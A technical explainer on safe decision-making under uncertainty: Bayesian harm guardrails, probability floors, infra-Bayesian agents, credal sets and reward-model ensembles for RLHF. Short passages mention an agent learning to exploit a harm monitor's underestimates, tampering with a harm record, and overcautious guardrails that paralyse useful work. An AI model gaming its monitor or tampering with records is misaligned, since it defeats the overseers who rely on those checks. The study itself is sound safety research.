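In the garage example, suppose the papers are keepsakes and β = 1 in the noisily rational model. The robot initially gives the keepsake hypothesis a probability of 0.5, so the reciprocal starts at 2. If the owner keeps a letter, which happens 73 per cent of the time, the posterior rises to 0.73 and the reciprocal falls to 1.37. If the owner bins it, the posterior falls to 0.27 and the reciprocal rises to 3.72. The average reciprocal, weighted by how often each outcome happens, is still 2.

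The reciprocal of the true theory's posterior behaves like a share price that never rises on average. An investor buys the share at the start and plans to sell as soon as the price reaches 1/d times what they paid. If the probability of reaching that price were above d, the plan would make a profit on average, which is impossible with such a share. So the reciprocal reaches 1/d times its starting value with probability at most d. Therefore, with probability at least 1 − d, the posterior of the true theory never falls below d times its prior.

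For a true theory with a prior of 0.001 and d = 0.05, the limit is 0.00005. A system that discards theories only below a cut-off lower than this therefore has at least a 95 per cent chance of never discarding the true one. The same guarantee applies to Cohen and Hutter's agent with a β of 0.99995, because the theories it ignores have a combined probability of less than 0.00005.

Bengio and colleagues show that nobody can improve this bound in general. Suppose two theories of the owner disagree only about the first letter. The true theory has a prior of 0.001 and gives a 5 per cent chance that the owner bins the letter, while the rival theory gives a 100 per cent chance. If the owner does bin it, the true theory's probability falls to about 0.00005. The agent never rules the true theory out, but later evidence can't raise its probability, because the two theories agree about everything that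 happens after the first letter.

### A limit on harm

Bengio and colleagues use the bound to build a guardrail that rejects an agent's proposed action if the probability of harm is too high. They compare the theories to a committee in which one member is right, but nobody knows which one. A vote could overrule that member. If the committee instead uses the most worried member's estimate, it can't underestimate the probability of harm.

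Not every member deserves the same hearing, so the guardrail ranks the theories by posterior. It keeps a theory if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and all the more likely ones. Any theory with a posterior of at least α passes this test. If α is below d times the prior of the true theory, then, with probability at least 1 − d and at every step,

true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm under any theory that the guardrail keeps

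Suppose the garage robot proposes to throw everything out, and the guardrail rejects actions with more than a 10 per cent chance of harm.

| What the papers are | Posterior | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Old newspapers | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| Mostly newspapers, with a few letters | 0.0999 | 0.05 |
| Newspapers and the owner's will | 0.0001 | 0.6 |

The average probability of harm is 0.014, so a guardrail that used the average would approve the action. With α just below 0.00005, the guardrail keeps all three theories, puts the probability of harm at up to 0.6 and rejects the action. With α = 0.001, it drops the third theory, lowers its estimate to 0.05 and approves the action. The designer has to choose α without knowing which theory is true, and therefore without knowing the true theory's prior.

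If the observations are independent draws from a fixed source, the posterior of the true theory approaches 1 as they accumulate, and the guardrail can consult only the single theory with the largest product of posterior and harm. But the proof doesn't give a number of observations after which this is safe, and a robot's observations seldom meet the condition because they depend on its earlier actions.

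Keeping unlikely theories also helps with faulty records of harm. One theory might define harm as what happens to the owner, and another as what the owner's complaint book records. While the book is accurate, both theories make the same predictions, so evidence can't separate them. If someone tampers with the book, the evidence will favour the second theory, which is wrong. But before any tampering, a guardrail with a low enough α will probably still have both theories. If the first theory counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can reject the first attempt to tamper.

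Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails in a simulated game with ten actions. Each action has ten yes-or-no features, and its average reward is the number of those features that appear on a hidden list. At the start, the agent considers all 1,024 possible lists equally likely. It mostly chooses actions with high expected rewards, but any single reward above a threshold causes an explosion and ends the game. This imitates a conflict between profit and safety. Each game lasted at most 25 steps, and the researchers ran 10,000 games for each guardrail and each limit on harm.

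A guardrail with α close to 1 rarely rejected an action, and explosions were frequent. With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. At intermediate values, it performed much like a guardrail that used the average probability of harm, and sometimes it allowed more explosions and earned less reward.

Even a guardrail that knew the true list, used as a comparison, allowed many explosions when the limit was 10 per cent, because a 10 per cent risk taken 25 times leads to an explosion 93 per cent of the time. Limiting the risk of each action therefore does not limit the total risk over a robot's lifetime.

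Each list had a prior of 1/1,024, so the theorem guarantees an estimate that is high enough 90 per cent of the time only if α is just under 0.0001. For larger values of α, the estimates were high enough much more often than the theorem guarantees, mostly because the guardrail overestimated the harm of fairly safe actions. But when an action had a 50 per cent chance of causing an explosion, a guardrail with a large α usually underestimated the risk.

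The experiment shows how quickly caution can make an agent useless, even when the true hypothesis is among those it considers and it can compute the posterior exactly. It doesn't test cases where either condition fails. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution among their open problems. However much data the system collects, some simple theories that fit the data may still imply that harmless actions are harmful. The researchers suggest that a mentor could help by demonstrating safe actions.

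### Floors under probabilities

The lower bound follows from Bayes' rule and applies only to the true theory. A designer could instead set a minimum probability, such as 1 per cent, for every account of human values. This is defensible if evidence can never settle what a person values. For example, the owner might come to treasure old letters after one conversation with a friend, or to want an empty garage after a different one, without anyone manipulating them.

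A floor also helps if the owner's values change. Suppose a robot started at even odds, with β = 1, and has seen the owner throw away 100 letters. If the owner then begins to value letters, an ordinary Bayesian robot needs to see the owner keep 100 letters to return to even odds, while a robot with a floor of 1 per cent needs to see five.

The objection is that a robot with a floor can repeat the same mistake forever. Suppose throwing out keepsakes is worth −1,000 instead of −6, and all the other garage rewards stay the same. An ordinary Bayesian robot throws everything out once the probability of the keepsake hypothesis falls below about 0.009. If the owner wants the space, five binned letters are enough to bring it below that threshold. With a floor of 0.01, the probability can't fall that low, so the robot boxes the papers in every garage this owner asks it to clear and loses 9 each time.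 Its regret grows in proportion to the number of garages, which learning theorists call linear regret and usually count as a failure to learn.

The robot can avoid this drawback if it chooses actions with its ordinary posterior and the designer uses the floor only to judge how serious an error would be. The best outcome under each of two sets of values may be a disaster under the other, even though the owner would be content with either outcome. An evaluation that keeps some weight on both sets would come closer to the owner's view than one based entirely on the set that ended up most probable. But used this way, the floor can't prevent a bad choice, because it doesn't affect what the robot does.

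The floor also has to be low if the list is long, since 1,000 hypotheses can't all have a probability above 0.1 per cent. And it doesn't protect a hypothesis that nobody listed.

### When the truth isn't on the list

In the archive example, the owner keeps the letters that mention the town and bins the rest. Suppose a KWIK learner has only two hypotheses, that the owner keeps every letter and that the owner bins every letter. It asks about the first letter, which doesn't mention the town, and the owner bins it. Only the second hypothesis remains, so the learner has no hypotheses that disagree and never asks again. It bins every letter that the owner wanted for the archive.

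The limit on questions makes this worse. Li and colleagues require it to hold even if the truth isn't on the list, although the predictions may then be wrong, so the learner has to stop asking even if it has learned nothing useful. They left open how to learn when the truth is missing. Szita and Szepesvári relaxed the requirement that the truth be on the list in *Agnostic KWIK Learning and Efficient Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (2011), and found that learning could become substantially slower, even in simple problems. According to Taylor and colleagues, the number of answers a person has to give may then grow exponentially with the number of features, even for weighted sums. They would prefer a learner that detects patterns none of its hypotheses can explain and flags its own predictions as doubtful.

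A Bayesian robot has a different problem with the archive, because if β = 1 and half the letters mention the town, in random order, the odds drift back and forth. After 100 letters, the numbers of kept and binned letters typically differ by about ten, which puts the odds at about 22,000 to 1 in favour of one wrong hypothesis or the other. Bengio and colleagues prove that in a case like this the posterior swings infinitely often between near-certainty in one hypothesis and near-certainty in the other. The lower bound gives no protection, since d times a prior of zero is zero.

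Cohen and Hutter's answer is to make the list enormous. It could include every world-model that a computer can simulate, so that hardly anything realistic is missing. But under the usual simplicity prior, a true theory that takes only 100 bits to describe starts at about 10⁻³⁰. With d = 0.05, the cut-off then has to be below about 4 × 10⁻³². A list that long will contain many theories in which some ordinary action leads to disaster, and the system can discard them only if it has evidence against them. A longer list therefore makes it more likely that the truth is present, but it also makes paralysis more likely. (Infra-Bayesian agents, which use sets of probability distributions, drop the assumption that the list contains the truth.)

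### Someone to ask, and time to compute

Like a robot with a feasible set, a learner that crosses hypotheses off a list can fail because of a single wrong answer. If the owner answers wrongly 1 per cent of the time, the chance of getting through 999 questions without an error is about 1 in 23,000. The noisy versions of KWIK learning tolerate random slips because they average over many answers, but they learn how likely the person is to give each answer, whether or not it is correct. If evaluators consistently mistake a robot hand in front of a ball for one grasping it, the learner will predict "grasping" with great confidence and stop asking.

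The pessimistic agent needs much less to match its mentor's performance. The mentor's policy only has to be among the agent's mentor-models. But to rule out a catastrophe, the designer has to trust the mentor not to cause it, because the theorem doesn't rule out events that the mentor causes first. The guardrail can run without anyone answering questions, but it needs data that are informative about harm, and Bengio and colleagues leave the source of those data to future work.

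None of the general methods is practical yet. Efficient KWIK algorithms exist only for simple cases, such as short lists and weighted sums of a few features. Cohen and Hutter describe their agent as intractable except with very simple sets of world-models. Their performance results hold only in the limit, and they give no figure for how long the agent takes to catch up with its mentor. They hope that better shortcuts for Bayesian reasoning will eventually make approximations possible.

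Bengio and colleagues suggest training a neural network to estimate the posterior, so that most of the computation happens before the system runs. The guardrail must also find the most worrying theory above the cut-off for each proposed action, and they expect this set of theories to be much harder to approximate than the posterior. The theorem assumes exact probabilities, but a network's estimates will contain errors. An agent that benefits from having its actions approved may learn to find actions whose harm the network underestimates.

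## Infra-Bayesian agents and sets of probabilities

When the garage owner kept only the letters that mentioned the town, a Bayesian robot became almost certain of either the space or the keepsake hypothesis, although both were wrong. Infra-Bayesianism allows hypotheses that are true but incomplete, such as "the chance that the owner keeps the next letter is at least 0.4", which is true if half the letters mention the town and come in random order. This hypothesis doesn't specify which letters the owner keeps, so many probability distributions fit it. An infra-Bayesian agent treats the set of these distributions as one hypothesis and judges each plan by the worst distribution in the set.

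Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who writes as Diffractor, have developed the theory since 2020. Their *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* presents it as a solution to misspecified priors and to hypothesis classes that don't contain the truth. The world includes people and other machines at least as complex as the agent, so no list of hypotheses the agent could work with is likely to include a complete description of the world, but an incomplete description is much easier to get right.

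### Weights where there are grounds for them

An infra-Bayesian agent still uses probabilities where it has grounds for them. Suppose the garage robot can box the papers only if it puts them in a cellar that floods three years in ten, and that flooded keepsakes are worth −3 instead of 2. The robot has good records of the floods, so it averages over them. It has no basis for a probability that the papers are keepsakes, so it assumes the worst about the papers. Boxing is worth 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 3 = 0.5 if they are keepsakes and 1 if the owner wants the space, so its worst case is 0.5. The robot boxes the papers, because the worst case is 0 for doing nothing and −6 for throwing everything out. A robot that also assumed the worst about floods would score boxing at −3 and do nothing.

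Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a small working agent of this kind. Its beliefs consist of a-measures, each of which combines a probability distribution μ with a scale λ and an offset b. If f is the value of each possible history under a plan, an a-measure gives the plan the value

λ × E_μ[f] + b

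At the start λ is 1 and b is 0, so this is the ordinary expected value. The agent scores each plan by the lowest value any of its a-measures gives, and picks the plan with the highest score. It averages a-measures into one when it has weights for them, and otherwise keeps them separate. An agent with only one a-measure is an ordinary Bayesian, and Aryal and colleagues found that it behaved exactly like one on four test problems.

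### Updating without a change of plan

If an agent updates a set of distributions in the obvious way, by applying Bayes' rule to each, and then plans for the worst case, it may abandon a plan after learning something the plan already allowed for. Economists call this dynamic inconsistency.

Suppose a third of owners want their papers scanned. The rest either want them boxed or prefer to sort them personally, in proportions the robot doesn't know. Let q be the share of owners who want boxing, which is between 0 and 2/3. If the owner sorts the papers, the result is worth 1 whatever the robot had planned. Otherwise it is worth 1 if the robot does what the owner wants and 0 if it doesn't. The robot will learn whether the owner is sorting the papers before it has to act.

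Before the robot finds out whether the owner will leave the job to it, a plan to box the papers is worth q + (2/3 − q), which is 2/3 for every q. A plan to scan them is worth 1/3 + (2/3 − q), which could be as low as 1/3, so the robot plans to box them. Then the owner leaves the job to the robot. If the robot applies Bayes' rule to each distribution, the probability that the owner wants scanning now ranges from 1/3 to 1, and the probability of wanting boxing ranges from 0 to 2/3. Scanning now has the better worst case, so the robot switches to scanning.

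An infra-Bayesian agent instead changes each a-measure as follows:

(λμ, b) → (λμL, b + λμ((1 − L)g))

L is 1 for histories that fit the observation and 0 for all others, so λμL keeps only the part of the distribution that fits. The function g gives the plan's value in each history, and λμ((1 − L)g) is the value the plan would have contributed in the histories now ruled out. The update adds this value to the offset instead of discarding it. The agent then rescales the whole set so that a plan worth 0 everywhere scores 0 and a plan worth 1 everywhere scores 1, which doesn't change the order of the plans.

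In the example, the value carried forward is the probability that the owner would have done the sorting.

| Share who want boxing | Value carried forward | Scan | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Worst case | | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The robot now boxes the papers, as it had planned. Boxing looked worst when nobody wanted it, but in that case most owners would have done the sorting, so the plan as a whole would still have done well. An agent that forgets this overestimates how bad that case was for its plan.

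A drawback of this rule is that the robot's choice depends on an outcome it has ruled out. If the result had been worth 0 when the owner did the sorting, the robot would have nothing to carry forward and would scan the papers. This will seem odd to anyone who thinks that only the remaining possibilities should matter. Gilboa and Schmeidler described an equivalent rule in 1993, before infra-Bayesianism.

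### The trap bandit

Aryal and colleagues tested their agent on bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options, called arms, and sees the reward from each choice. In one problem, arm 1 gives a reward with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The probabilities can change every round, and an adversary may be choosing them. The infra-Bayesian agent always picks arm 2, which guarantees a reward in at least 40% of rounds on average. It would do so even if arm 1 had given more rewards so far, because the adversary might be luring it to arm 1.

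A Bayesian needs a prior to choose, and some priors lead it to pick arm 1. But Aryal and colleagues point out that a uniform prior over the permitted probabilities also favours arm 2, since the average is 0.5 for arm 1 and 0.6 for arm 2. The example shows that a Bayesian's choice depends on its prior, but it doesn't show that a Bayesian must do worse.

In the other experiment, the trap bandit, one arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a safe world, the arms differ only in these probabilities. In a risky world, the arm with the higher probability also occasionally loses the agent 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to which arm gives rewards more often, but not to whether the world is risky. The Bayesian agents have a prior for both and pick the arm with the highest expected reward. Regret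 in the table is relative to an agent that knows everything about the world.

| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior for risky 0.99 | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior for risky 0.01 | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
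| 1% | Bayesian, prior for risky 0.01 | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

With the wrong prior, the Bayesian agent kept pulling the trapped arm. Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws a hypothesis from its posterior and acts as if it were true, barely helped, and catastrophes still occurred in 64.5 per cent of runs.

The figures fit runs of 100 pulls in which each pull of the trapped arm has a 1 per cent chance of disaster. Each pull of that arm would then add 9.6 to expected regret, and each pull of the worse arm in a safe world would add 0.4. So the infra-Bayesian's median regret of 39.6 in mostly safe worlds means it typically chose the worse arm in 99 of the 100 pulls. If the medians are treated as averages, the Bayesian with a prior of 0.01 does better than the infra-Bayesian when fewer than about 6 per cent of worlds are risky.

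A Bayesian also doesn't need an accurate prior to avoid the trap. Once it knows which arm gives a reward more often, it expects a reward of 0.7 − 10p from that arm, where p is the probability that the world is risky, and 0.3 from the other. It avoids the trap whenever p is above 0.04, so a Bayesian that started at even odds would have avoided it too. The experiment shows that an infra-Bayesian agent is protected from a prior far too confident of safety, but a less confident prior would have given the same protection.

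The agents in the experiment are uncertain about their environment, not about human values. They see their rewards directly and never have to work out what a person wants. The implementation also handles only small sets of hypotheses, and only choices that don't affect later rounds.

### Whether one prior is enough

Bayesians reply that a single prior over an unknown quantity is enough to represent uncertainty about it, so an agent doesn't need a set of priors. Someone who doesn't know how a coin is biased can spread probability over the possible biases and update after each toss. In the sorting example, the robot could spread its probability evenly over values of q from 0 to 2/3, and would then expect a third of owners to want boxing. On this view, a prior describes what an agent believes before it has much evidence, so a lack of strong evidence for the prior is not an objection to it.

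Defenders of sets of probabilities answer that nothing determines which prior to use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes an example from the philosopher Adam Elga, in which a stranger takes a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It is hard to justify any one number for the probability that the next object is toothpaste.

Sets are also useful when an agent has good probabilities for two facts but doesn't know how they are related. Suppose the robot has reliable records showing that 70 per cent of owners want to keep letters and 60 per cent want to keep photographs. The share who want to keep both could be anything from 30 to 60 per cent. To choose a single figure, the robot has to assume something about how the two preferences are related that isn't in the records. If it assumes they are independent, for example, it gets 42 per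 cent.

A set can also show how much evidence supports a probability of 0.5. Bayesians reply that one more toss changes the probability much more for an untested coin than for one that has landed heads 50 times in 100. But this difference doesn't give the Bayesian a reason to prefer a bet on the tested coin now.

So8res, a writer on the forum LessWrong, argues that people shouldn't have this preference anyway. As with Ellsberg's urns, much of it may come from suspicion of whoever offers the bet, which a Bayesian can share, or from risk aversion and loss aversion. So8res describes a friend who thinks the chance of heads is between 0.4 and 0.6 and decides by the worst case. One bet wins 60 cents on heads and loses 50 on tails, and another wins 60 cents on tails and loses 50 on heads. Each has a worst-case expected value of −6 cents, so the friend refuses either bet alone but accepts the pair,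 which guarantees a gain of 10 cents. A Bayesian who puts the chance of heads at 0.5 accepts each bet separately and gets the 10 cents too.

The friend's policy works only if both bets are available together, and So8res objects that in life an opportunity often passes before the next one arrives. Elga used a similar pair of bets, offered one after the other, to argue that no decision rule for sets of probabilities could forbid refusing both, but he later accepted that some rules do. An infra-Bayesian agent that knows both bets are coming compares whole plans and accepts both. But if it doesn't expect the second bet, it refuses the first and may end up with nothing.

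### Learning from ignorance

A set can be so wide that evidence has no effect on it. In the garage example, a robot that starts with every probability from 0 to 1 for the keepsake hypothesis learns nothing from what the owner does, because every posterior can be reached from some prior in the set. A slightly narrower set avoids this. With β = 1, a range of 0.01 to 0.99 shrinks to between 0.995 and 1 after the owner keeps ten letters. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peter Walley thought it appropriate that an agent with no information learns nothing, and recommended nearly uninformative sets for practical use.

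Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model, from 1996, is a set of this kind. Suppose a person has chosen A in n out of N choices. Each prior in the set counts for as much as s imaginary earlier choices, and the priors differ only in what share of those choices went to A. The probability that the person chooses A next is then between

n / (N + s) and (n + s) / (N + s)

Before any choices, the range runs from 0 to 1. It narrows from the first choice on because evidence can change every prior in the set. If s is 2, the range is 8/12 to 10/12 (0.667 to 0.833) after the person has chosen A in 8 out of 10 choices, and 0.784 to 0.804 after 80 out of 100.

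Suppose a robot should order A without asking only if the probability that the person would choose it is above 0.7. If the person has chosen A 8 times out of 10, the Dirichlet model's range of probabilities includes 0.7, so a cautious robot asks. If the person has chosen A 80 times out of 100, the whole range is above 0.7 and the robot doesn't need to ask. A Bayesian robot with a flat prior estimates the probability at 0.75 in the first case and 0.794 in the second, so it orders A both times. If the designer then adds an option C that the person has never chosen, the flat-prior estimate after ten choices drops from 9/12 to 9/13, or about 0.69, and the Bayesian robot starts asking. The Dirichlet model's range stays the same because it doesn't depend on the number of options.

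The designer still has to choose s. With s = 1, the range after ten choices would be 0.727 to 0.818, and the robot would order A without asking. The model therefore replaces an arbitrary prior with an arbitrary level of caution, which is easier to explain but no better supported by evidence. It also predicts only the person's choices rather than their values, so a narrow range could just mean that the person is reliably tempted by donuts.

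Another remedy, described in *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating* (Kovach, 2021), is to remove every prior under which the evidence was too unlikely, then apply Bayes' rule to the rest. At one extreme, this rule updates every prior, and at the other it updates only those that made the evidence most likely. Suppose the robot has three priors for the keepsake hypothesis, 0.01, 0.5 and 0.99, and the owner keeps three letters.

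| Prior | Probability of three kept letters | Posterior |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.95 |
| 0.99 | 0.39 | 0.9995 |

If the robot keeps all three priors, its range is 0.17 to 0.9995. If it drops any prior that made the evidence less than half as likely as the best prior did, its range is 0.95 to 0.9995. If it keeps only the best prior, it is almost certain after three letters. A stricter threshold makes the robot learn faster but also makes it more likely to discard a sensible prior after a few unusual choices.

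### When evidence widens the range

Evidence can also make a set wider, which statisticians call dilation. Suppose the robot knows from good records that half of all owners with papers like these want to keep them. It asks a neighbour what this owner wants, but has no idea how reliable the neighbour is, so the probability r that the neighbour is right could be anything from 0 to 1. If the neighbour answers "keepsakes", the probability of the keepsake hypothesis becomes r. If the neighbour answers "space", it becomes 1 − r. Either answer therefore widens the robot's probability from exactly 0.5 to the whole range from 0 to 1.

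Before the robot asks, its probability is 0.5, so throwing everything out is worth 2 and boxing the papers is worth 1.5, and it throws everything out. After either answer, throwing everything out is worth −6 in the worst case and boxing the papers is worth 1, so it boxes them. A robot that foresaw this would choose not to ask, which is one way an agent with a credal set can refuse free information.

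The philosopher Roger White argued that dilation shows sets of priors to be a mistake. On his view, if the robot knows that its range will be 0 to 1 whatever the neighbour says, its range should be 0 to 1 already. Defenders reply that the neighbour's two possible answers produce different sets, even though the ranges match. A distribution that trusts the neighbour moves towards keepsakes after one answer and towards space after the other. A group of Bayesians who agreed about the owner but disagreed about the neighbour would also end up far apart, and none of them would have reasoned badly.

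This reply explains why the range widens, but the robot still makes a worse plan after asking. The infra-Bayesian update removes that problem. Before the robot asks, a plan to throw everything out regardless of the answer is worth 2 for every r, and no other plan has a better worst case. If the neighbour then says "keepsakes", the robot still counts what the plan would have been worth after the other answer, so it throws everything out anyway. It ignores a neighbour whose reliability it can't judge, as would a Bayesian who thought the neighbour was as likely to be wrong as right.

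### Ignorance in universal agents

Sets of probabilities also appear in the theory of AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every environment a computer program could simulate and gives more weight to simpler programs. Some of these programs stop making predictions after a while, and no algorithm can identify all of them in advance. The agent's probabilities for the next observation can therefore add up to less than 1. For example, a program might assign a probability of 0.5 to the owner keeping the next letter and 0.3 to the owner binning it, leaving 0.2 unassigned.

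Researchers have often treated the missing 0.2 as the chance that the agent dies. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) argue in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that treating it as ignorance is just as natural. The 0.2 could then belong to either outcome, which gives a credal set where the chance that the owner keeps the letter ranges from 0.5 to 0.7. To evaluate a plan, they use a Choquet integral, a type of average for probabilities that don't add up to 1. Here the integral equals the lowest expected value across the credal set, because it assigns all the missing probability to the worst possible continuation.

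If rewards can be zero but never negative, the two interpretations give the same value, because the worst continuation is a reward of zero forever. With other rewards, they can lead to opposite choices. In an example from Wyeth and Hutter, a safe action gives a reward of 1 each round, while a risky action gives 2 but has a 50 per cent chance of ending the predictions. The first round's reward is weighted by 1/2, and the weight halves each round after that. If the end of the predictions means death, always taking the risky action is worth 2/3, compared with 1 for the safe action. If it means ignorance, the worst continuation still gives 1 a round, the lowest reward in this environment, so the risky action is worth 4/3 and becomes the better choice. As with maximin in the garage, the result depends on where the designer sets the zero point.

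Negative rewards have the reverse effect. An agent that expects only negative rewards would prefer death, which is worth 0. Under the ignorance interpretation, however, it expects the lowest reward to continue.

Wyeth and Hutter also extend AIXI from maximising a reward signal to maximising any continuous utility function over whole histories, which could let designers specify their own goal. If the utilities are never negative and a program can approximate them from below, a program can also approximate the value of the best plan from below using the Choquet integral, though without a known bound on the remaining error. This isn't always possible under the death interpretation. But being easier to compute doesn't make the Choquet integral a better rule, and Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that treating the missing probability as ignorance doesn't in itself justify assuming the worst.

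### When a computer can find the robust choice

An infra-Bayesian agent has to find the plan with the best worst case and learn which set of distributions is the true one. Kosoy combined these tasks in a bandit problem where each arm has its own unknown credal set. In each round, the learner picks an arm, and an adversary picks any distribution from that arm's set. The learner already knows how much each outcome is worth, and it sees which outcome occurs.

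Kosoy's definition of regret compares the learner's reward with the best reward it could have guaranteed, not with the best reward that was possible in hindsight. Suppose one arm gives a reward between 0.3 and 0.7 each round and another gives between 0.4 and 0.8. The best guarantee is 0.4 a round, so a learner that averages 0.4 has no regret, even if the first arm would have given 0.7 every time. Aryal and colleagues measured regret against the best arm in the true world, and by that measure the infra-Bayesian agent's regret can keep growing in proportion to the number of rounds. Kosoy's benchmark is lower, so it is achievable when the environment is partly adversarial.

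In Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, the learner runs in polynomial time and has a regret of about √T over T rounds, which is the best possible rate apart from logarithmic factors. With 100 times as many rounds, regret per round falls by a factor of about ten. The learner keeps a record of which outcomes seem possible for each arm. It scores an arm by its worst outcome, but first adds a bonus to each outcome, which is larger the worse the outcome fits the record. Bad outcomes unlike anything seen so far therefore count for less, so the learner is optimistic about how much an adversary can do until it sees otherwise. It plays the arm with the best score until the average result strays too far from the record, then enlarges the record and chooses again. The longer it has played the arm, the smaller the gap that makes it stop. (The paper credits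 the language model GPT-6 Astra with improving the bound from T^(2/3) to √T.)

The result applies only when the arms and the outcomes each form a ball, rewards are linear, and linear equations define which average outcomes are possible for each arm. The set defined by these equations must also not be tangent, or nearly tangent, to the ball of outcomes. Small changes make the problem NP-hard. For example, it becomes NP-hard if the arms form a general polytope, a shape with flat faces, or if the outcomes form a simplex, the set of all ways to divide probability among a fixed list of results. A designer might well want such a list, with entries such as "the owner is pleased" and "the owner is upset".

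In these cases, finding the best arm is hard even when the true hypothesis is known, so learning isn't the only difficulty. Kosoy and Pathak also constructed a problem in which learning is hard even though finding the best arm is easy once the hypothesis is known. NP-hardness concerns the worst case as problems grow, so small problems may remain manageable. For larger ones, a designer who replaces a doubtful prior with a set of distributions may have a rule that no known algorithm can follow efficiently.

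## Uncertainty in the reward models that train language models

The infra-Bayesian agent that Aryal and colleagues built can handle only small sets of hypotheses. The reward model used to train a language assistant is a neural network with millions or billions of weights, and each setting of those weights is a different hypothesis about what people want. Nobody can list these hypotheses or apply Bayes' rule to them exactly, so engineers use approximations.

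### From comparisons to a single score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback begins with people comparing two answers to the same prompt. A reward model gives each answer a score, and the Bradley–Terry model (the noisily rational model with two options and β = 1) converts the difference between the two scores into the probability that a person prefers each answer.

Engineers usually start from a pretrained language model and replace its last layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number. They then adjust the weights to make people's recorded choices as probable as possible. In the next stage they train the language model itself to maximise

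average reward − τ × KL

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities for different answers have moved from their starting values. τ sets the size of the penalty. The standard algorithm for this stage is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Best-of-N sampling is a simpler alternative that leaves the language model unchanged. It generates N answers and returns the one with the highest score.

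A reward model's single score does not show how much the human comparisons used to train it leave undecided. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, differing only in their random seeds. On a summarising task, the largest models agreed with people's choices 71.4 per cent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. But two of these models built from differently seeded language models disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 summaries was best. Testing any one of the 25 on its own would not have revealed a problem, even though each would have trained a different assistant.

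The comparisons also lose information. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) points out that a person who is 51 per cent sure that one answer is better gives the same label as a person who is 99 per cent sure, and so does someone forced to choose between answers they can't rank.

### How optimisation finds the errors

Suppose one answer in 1,000 is bad but gets a very high score because of a flaw in the reward model. If the language model generates one answer, the user has a 0.1 per cent chance of getting a bad one. With best-of-512 sampling, which generates 512 answers and returns the one with the highest score, the chance is about 40 per cent. The reward model is equally accurate in both cases, but picking the top score favours the answers it overrates.

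*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) shows that, in the worst cases, the expected loss from best-of-N sampling is at least a constant times the smaller of 1 and √N × ε, where N is the number of responses sampled and ε is the reward model's typical error. If ε is 0.01, this bound grows tenfold as N goes from 100 to 10,000, where it reaches its maximum.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measured the effect on problems with checkable answers. On school arithmetic problems, best-of-N sampling was 79.3 per cent accurate at its best value of N and 71.5 per cent accurate at N = 512. On BigBench-Hard, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, accuracy fell from 17.3 per cent to 1.7 per cent.

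### Four reward models, two answers

One remedy is to train an ensemble of several reward models and lower an answer's reward when they disagree about it. For example, if four reward models give answer A scores of 9, 8, 2 and 9, and answer B scores of 6, 6, 5 and 6, A's reward is lowered more because its scores vary more.

| Rule | Answer A | Answer B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 7 | 5.75 | A |
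| Minimum | 2 | 5 | B |
| Mean less one standard deviation | 4.08 | 5.32 | B |
| Mean less 0.1 × variance | 6.15 | 5.73 | A |
| Mean less 0.5 × variance | 2.75 | 5.66 | B |

The third model's score of 2 may reflect a real fault in A or an error in the model. Taking the minimum guards completely against the first possibility, since it overestimates an answer's reward only if every model does. The other rules require the designer to choose how much weight to give each possibility. B wins if the penalty is more than about half a standard deviation.

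As with maximin in the garage, the cautious rules depend on each reward model's zero point. Adding 10 to a reward model's scores for every answer to a prompt changes none of its predicted choices. With 10 added to the third model's scores, A would score 9, 8, 12 and 9, and B would score 6, 6, 15 and 6. A would then win under both the minimum and the mean less one standard deviation. Eisenstein and colleagues prevent this with an extra training term that pulls the sum of the two scores in each compared pair towards zero.

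Hahami and colleagues derive the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty from one formula. An adversary may shift probability towards the reward models that give an answer low scores, but pays τ for each unit of KL divergence between the shifted probabilities and the original ones. The lowest total the adversary can reach is

effective reward = −τ × log(average of exp(−score / τ))

With τ = 10, shifting weight between models carries a large penalty. The adversary raises the third model's weight from 25 to 39 per cent when scoring answer A, and A still wins by 6.53 to 5.74. With τ = 1, the third model gets almost all the weight for A, and B wins by 5.64 to 3.38. A very large τ gives the mean score, and a τ close to zero gives the minimum. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the formula equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2τ.

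A's four scores are far from normally distributed. With τ = 0.5, the variance penalty puts A at −1.5, lower than any of the four models rated it, while the exact formula gives 2.69. Small ensembles also estimate the variance badly, with a typical error of about 71 per cent for five members, according to Hahami and colleagues. They still recommend the variance penalty as a default for small ensembles, because the exact formula is sensitive to a single low score. For heavy-tailed distributions, they suggest a measure such as CVaR, though their paper contains no experiments.

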